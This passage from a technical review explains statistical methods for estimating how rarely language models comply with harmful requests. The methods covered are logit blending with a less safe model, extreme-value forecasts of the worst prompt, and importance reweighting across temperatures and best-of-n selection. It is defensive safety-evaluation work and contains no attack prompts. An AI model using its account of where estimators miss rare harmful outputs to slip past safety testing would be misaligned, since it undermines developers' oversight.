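Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, also uses a less safe version of the tested model, but blends the two models instead of reweighting samples. At each step, the program computes both models' logits and mixes them:

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\,z_{\text{tested}} + (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{less safe}}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the blend is the tested model. The developer measures how often the blend complies at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$. Suppose the blend complies 40% of the time at $\alpha = 0.4$, 10% at 0.5 and 2.5% at 0.6. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by four, so four more steps give a rate of 0.0098% at $\alpha = 1$, or about 1 in 10,000.

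The method was tested on Qwen 3 4B at temperature 1, using harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to predict which of these requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. Extrapolation separated them from the rest as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples, and better than importance sampling did. The test measures only how well a method ranks the requests, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too low would have got the same score.

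The straight line is an empirical pattern, and the developers used only points where compliance was below 50%. We would expect this pattern when one token decides between refusing and complying, because mixing the logits makes the log odds of the two tokens exactly linear in $\alpha$, and for small probabilities the log odds almost equal the log probability.

The line can fail badly when there are two harmful openings. Suppose the less safe model produces the first opening nine times as often as a refusal, while the tested model produces it once in a million tries. Both models produce the second opening about once in 10,000 tries. As $\alpha$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the blend's compliance rate falls from 27% to 1.5%, and it almost always complies with the first opening. The fitted line then predicts a harm probability of a few in a million, but the true value is about 1 in 10,000. Importance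 sampling from the less safe model would also work poorly, because the second opening is as rare in that model as in the tested one.

### Forecasting the worst prompt among many

A developer may also want to know how dangerous the worst prompt users send will be. Jones and colleagues estimate this by extrapolating from a small set of prompts to a much larger one, whereas the Beta method for repeated sampling extrapolates to more attempts at the same prompts.

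They first convert each prompt's harm probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. They assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel, one of the three limiting shapes in extreme value theory. The share $S$ of prompts scoring above $\psi$ then satisfies

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

once $\psi$ is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The worst of $n$ prompts should lie near the point where $S = 1/n$, which gives

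$$-\log p_n = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Since $a$ is negative, $-\log p_n$ shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in $n$. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a $p$ of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log_{10} p_n$ has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value, so the forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

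The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a log-normal distribution to the probabilities for all the test prompts instead of concentrating on the highest ones.

| Method | Average error, in powers of ten | Forecasts that were too low |
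|---|---|---|
| Ten highest scores | 1.7 | 34% |
| Log-normal | 2.4 | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts from the ten highest scores were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method did better with a larger test set. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of 10.

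Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other wording. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku checked whole sampled responses for a telltale keyword, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The line is also fitted to only ten values, so one unusual prompt in the test set can change its slope. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set, but attackers who adapt to the model will not.

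Angell and colleagues used their own estimates for a similar forecast. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts with harm probability at or below $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

This method predicted the results for held-out rewrites well. But without a fitted tail, it assigns zero probability to prompts worse than the worst one tested, so it cannot replace extrapolation when $n$ is much larger than the test set.

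### Rare prompts and rare stories

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied rare events that come from random prompts rather than from random sampling of the output, which was deterministic under greedy decoding. It estimated how often a random prompt would make a small model choose a particular next token, for probabilities between 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 100,000. Importance sampling over prompts did best, followed by methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extended it into the tail. Both did better than plain sampling.

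Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because it doesn't need to find an example. The Alignment Research Center's summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to work out by treating the hash as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by sampling rare events in the space of internal activity.

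Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, looked for unusually difficult language in the output of a small model that writes children's stories. Their program repeatedly rewrites the end of a story and tends to keep changes that make the readability score more extreme. It then reweights the results to recover the original probabilities. This reached scores orders of magnitude rarer than about 4 million ordinary stories could show. The method relies on a score that rises gradually towards the rare event, which a yes-or-no label for harm does not provide. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

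### Changing the temperature

The estimates from Angell and colleagues, Dorman and colleagues, and logit path extrapolation all come from sampling at temperature 1, so they do not give $p$ at any other temperature. Two prompts that both have a $p$ of 1 in 10,000 at temperature 1 can differ by a factor of about 150 at temperature 0.7. This happens if a single token decides the outcome for one prompt, while the outcome for the other depends on four choices at which the harmful token is the most likely.

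A developer who has kept the logits can do better, because samples from one temperature can serve as a proposal for another. The weight for moving from temperature $T'$ to temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{P_T(y)}{P_{T'}(y)} = \prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{P_T(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{P_{T'}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Any harmful response that is possible under the target settings must also be possible under the sampling settings. Untruncated samples can therefore be used to estimate harm probabilities for a truncated sampler, with a weight of zero for any response containing a token that truncation deletes. Samples drawn with top-p or greedy decoding generally can't be used to estimate them for an untruncated sampler.

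This can work well for short responses. In the single-token case, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 makes harmful responses about 22 times as common, and each then gets a weight of about 0.046. In a long response, however, every later token also multiplies the weight by a ratio. Each ratio may be close to 1, but as Yang and colleagues point out, the small differences accumulate until a few samples dominate the estimate.

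Suppose the rest of the harmful answer is a series of harmless choices between two tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1. The table shows how many times fewer samples the developer needs with reweighting than with plain sampling at temperature 1. Values below 1 mean that reweighting needs more samples.

| Sampling temperature | 20 further tokens | 100 further tokens | 300 further tokens |
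|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 8.0 | 0.16 | under 0.00001 |

At temperature 1.5, reweighting is eight times as efficient as plain sampling for a 20-token answer and useless for a 300-token one. Real text has many more options at each step, including the irrelevant tokens that make responses incoherent at high temperatures, so the loss of efficiency could be greater. If the opening alone determines whether the answer is harmful, the developer can avoid this loss by raising the temperature for the opening and returning it to 1 afterwards. Tokens drawn at the target temperature have a ratio of 1, so the 22-fold gain stays the same at any length.

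### Adding best-of-n selection

An estimate of $p$ doesn't give the probability that best-of-n selection returns a harmful response, because that also depends on how the harmful responses score. But the same samples can provide both. Each harmful sample needs one more factor, the weight $n\,u^{n-1}$ for its score quantile:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(y_i)\,\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,n\,u_i^{\,n-1}$$

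The developer can estimate the quantile $u_i$ from plain samples of the tested model, nearly all of them harmless.

A thousand plain samples are enough for $n = 16$, where an error of 0.001 in $u$ changes the weight by less than 2%. At $n = 10{,}000$, the same error can change the weight by a factor of more than 20,000, and the developer would need far more than 10,000 plain samples to estimate $u$ accurately for the top scores. The proposal also has to produce the highest-scoring harmful responses often enough. Sampling from a less safe model that usually gives blunt, low-scoring harmful answers might give a good estimate of $p$ but miss the polished harmful answers that selection would return.
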